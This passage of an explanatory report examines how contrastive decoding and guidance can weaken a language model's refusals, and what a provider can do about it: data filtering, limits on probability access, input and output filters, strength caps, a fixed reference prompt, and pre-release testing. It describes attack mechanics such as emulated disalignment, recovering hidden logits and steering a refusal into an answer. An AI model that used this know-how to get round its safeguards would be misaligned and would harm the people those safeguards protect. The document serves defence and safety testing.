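Removing knowledge after training seems less reliable than never including it. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences, including one that trains a model to unlearn harmful answers, and continued retraining weakened all of them. Unlearning also leaves an earlier version of the model, which an attacker can contrast with the new one to recover the removed data, as in *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. Filtering the data out before training leaves no such version to compare.

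Hossain and colleagues did not test models whose developers had removed dangerous knowledge, so filtering's advantage against guidance remains a prediction from the formula. Filtering also can't prevent harms that require no special knowledge. Emulated disalignment turned a question about Thanksgiving into a hateful rant that required only ordinary words and common prejudices. And some dangerous facts are useful to toxicologists or security engineers, so removing them makes the model worse for those users.

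### What a hosted model reveals

To apply a contrast to a hosted model, a customer needs the next-token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from a chosen token. When Liu and colleagues applied proxy tuning to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's API provided the probabilities but always started a new reply, so they could steer one token but not a long answer. Steering that token raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent events from 54.2% to 56.5%.

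For some models, OpenAI's API can return up to twenty token probabilities and accept a bias on chosen tokens. Anthropic tells customers of its newest models to leave out even the temperature. A token bias is cruder than guidance because it adjusts the same tokens by the same amount at every position. It can still change how likely a model is to refuse, so providers should test it for safety too.

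Liu and colleagues encourage developers to share output probabilities "at a minimum", so that customers can adapt a model while its weights stay private. Zhou and colleagues warn that providers must balance this transparency against misuse. A provider would find it hard to allow adaptation and block misuse by looking at the probabilities alone. The customer runs the small models and does the subtraction on their own computer, so the provider sees only requests for the next token and can't tell which small models are involved. But it can read the text the customer sends back at each step.

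It is unclear how much harm this access would allow. Zhao and colleagues found that the most likely tokens of safe and unsafe Llama 2 models overlap, so a list of twenty would probably include many of the tokens a harmful answer needs. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) notes that attacks on logits may work less well when an API hides the probabilities. Hiding them may not fully prevent these attacks, since Zhao and colleagues point to techniques for recovering undisclosed logits.

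A provider could avoid much of this dilemma by computing the contrast itself and offering the strength as a setting. Customers would get more control over tone and persona without seeing any probabilities. The provider would know both prompts and the strength, and could refuse combinations it had found unsafe in testing. Proxy tuning on a customer's own data would still require the probabilities or a way to upload the small models.

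### Filters

Input filters that detect harmful requests may help against attacks on the logits. These attacks can leave the request in plain language, which should be easier to classify than a disguised request. An input filter can also check the system prompt for an instruction to answer everything. Rachidy and colleagues argue that input filters can't stop these attacks, because the attacks act after the model has processed the prompt. Their objection is much more convincing for filters that look for strange wording, since a plain-language request may not contain any.

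An output filter can catch a harmful answer however the decoder produced it, but only if it detects the harm. Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how well filters do this, because they measured harm with OpenAI's moderation tool and Llama Guard, which a provider could also use as filters. On one set of harmful queries, Llama Guard flagged 60.2% of the responses generated by applying emulated disalignment to Llama 2, and OpenAI's tool flagged 35.5%. At least 24.7% of the responses would therefore have passed OpenAI's tool but not Llama Guard.

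Llama Guard may have been wrong about some of them, and it had the advantage of seeing the query. Both tools date from 2023 or earlier, so the gap is weak evidence about current filters. Still, it suggests that providers should test their filters on guided text, including fiction, rather than assume the filters will catch what guidance lets through. In the crime story, the filter would have to allow a menacing poisoner but flag any working recipe he gives.

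A provider could also add a decoding defence such as SafeDecoding or ROSE. According to *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025), most methods that adjust probabilities for safety require additional training and at least one run of the full model per token. If customers could also amplify their system prompts through contrastive decoding, both adjustments would act on the same logits, and amplifying a customer's persona might cancel the provider's adjustment towards caution.

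### Limiting the strength

A cap on α limits how far guidance can move a refusal. By the log-odds formula, a cap of 1 would protect any refusal that keeps at least half of the lead it has under the prompt alone, and a cap of 0.5 would protect any that keeps at least a third. Judging by the guidance strengths that worked best for Dong and colleagues, a cap of 1 would preserve most of the benefit for formatting but make some personas less convincing.

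The cap doesn't limit the prompt itself. A customer who reaches the maximum strength can still write a more forceful prompt, and some role prompts draw out harmful answers without any guidance. No single cap suits every model either, because the same prompt may barely affect one model's refusals and almost overturn another's.

A plausibility cutoff could give more targeted protection if the provider based it on the default system prompt. In the earlier example, "Sorry" had a probability of 95% with the default prompt and 70% with the custom one, while "Sure" had 2% and 25%. Suppose the cutoff removes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. If the decoder applies it to the custom prompt's probabilities, "Sure" passes, and guidance at α = 1 makes it the most likely opening. If the decoder applies it to the default prompt's probabilities, "Sure" falls below the 9.5%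 threshold and is removed, so the response still opens with "Sorry".

This version would also block changes unrelated to safety. For example, a model told to play a weak student could no longer get a sum wrong if the default assistant was confident of the right answer. The provider might have to apply the stricter cutoff only when a classifier flags the request as risky, which would make the safeguard depend on that classifier. Dong and colleagues didn't test a cap or this kind of cutoff on harmful requests, so these effects are predictions from the arithmetic.

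### Fixing the reference prompt

Guidance between two prompts subtracts the effect of one of them, called the reference prompt. If the reference prompt contains safety instructions that the custom prompt lacks, guidance pushes the model away from those instructions, as Self-CD does deliberately. A provider can prevent this if it writes the reference prompt and puts the same safety instructions in both prompts.

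The invented figures below show how far "Sorry" leads "Sure" after a harmful request. A negative lead means that the model starts to answer.

| Where the safety instructions appear | Lead with custom prompt | Lead with reference prompt | Guided lead, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference prompt only | 2 | 7 | −3 |
| Neither prompt | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Both prompts | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Both prompts, but the persona weakens them | 3 | 7 | −1 |

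Putting the safety instructions in both prompts gives the safest result as long as they work about equally well in each. As the last row shows, matching the wording doesn't guarantee that the safety effect cancels. If the persona makes the model attend less to the instructions, their effect is weaker in the custom prompt than in the reference prompt, and guidance amplifies that loss.

If a provider fixes the reference prompt, customers can no longer write their own negative prompts, like the one that helped Dong and colleagues keep Llama-3.1-8B on topic. The provider might offer a few tested reference prompts instead. Dong and colleagues didn't test a fixed reference prompt on harmful requests.

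### Testing a setting before release

*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) provides a template for testing a different change to decoding. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them, which speeds up generation. If the check worked imperfectly, an unsafe draft model could make the final text less safe.

The test runs the large model on the same prompts with and without the draft model, then checks whether each pair of outputs is identical and how much the rates of safe behaviour differ. It also includes an equivalence test to determine whether the data can rule out a difference of three percentage points or more in either direction. This is more demanding than finding no significant difference, because a small experiment can easily miss a difference that exists.

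Kadadekar found no detectable loss of safety from speculative decoding in small Llama and Qwen models. Even a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers led to exactly the same final text as an ordinary one in all 4,006 comparisons. This is expected at temperature zero, where the large model has one preferred token at each position and rejects any other.

The test has weaknesses that a provider would need to fix. It covered only temperature zero and included no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it couldn't detect over-refusal. Kadadekar chose the limit for an acceptable effect size after seeing the data, although the main result would also pass a conventional limit. The main experiment could reliably detect only differences of 7 to 8 points for each pair of models, which is hard to reconcile with a three-point margin.

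Guidance needs a different standard because it is supposed to change the text. For each guidance strength, the provider should test whether it can rule out a meaningful rise in harmful answers compared with α = 0. Suppose the model helps with 5% of harmful requests under ordinary decoding, and guidance does not change that rate. If the responses are independent, the provider would need about 650 requests per setting for an 80% chance of ruling out a three-percentage-point rise at the usual 5% error rate. Comparing responses to the same requests at both settings could reduce that number.

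The provider should also measure refusals of harmless requests and the quality of ordinary replies, since a setting could appear safe because the model refuses everything or writes nonsense. It needs these measurements at every strength it offers. Testing only the minimum and maximum could miss the worst setting, because harm can peak at a middle strength, as it did for Zhou and colleagues. Since every strength needs testing, a few fixed strengths would be easier to test than a continuous slider.

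Testing with direct requests isn't enough either, because it missed most of the damage when Xiong and colleagues steered GPT-OSS-20B. A provider should therefore also test with jailbreaks and with system prompts that customers are likely to use, such as personas and formatting rules. It should run the tests at every temperature it allows, both without its filters, to see whether guidance weakens the model's own refusals, and with them, to see what reaches the customer.

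Customers will still write prompts that the provider never tested. When a customer saves a new system prompt, the provider could run a fixed set of harmful requests at α = 0 and measure how much the prompt reduces a refusal's lead over an answer. The log-odds formula would give a rough estimate of the strength at which refusals start to fail, and the provider could set a lower maximum for that prompt. The provider would need to check the estimate against complete replies before relying on it.
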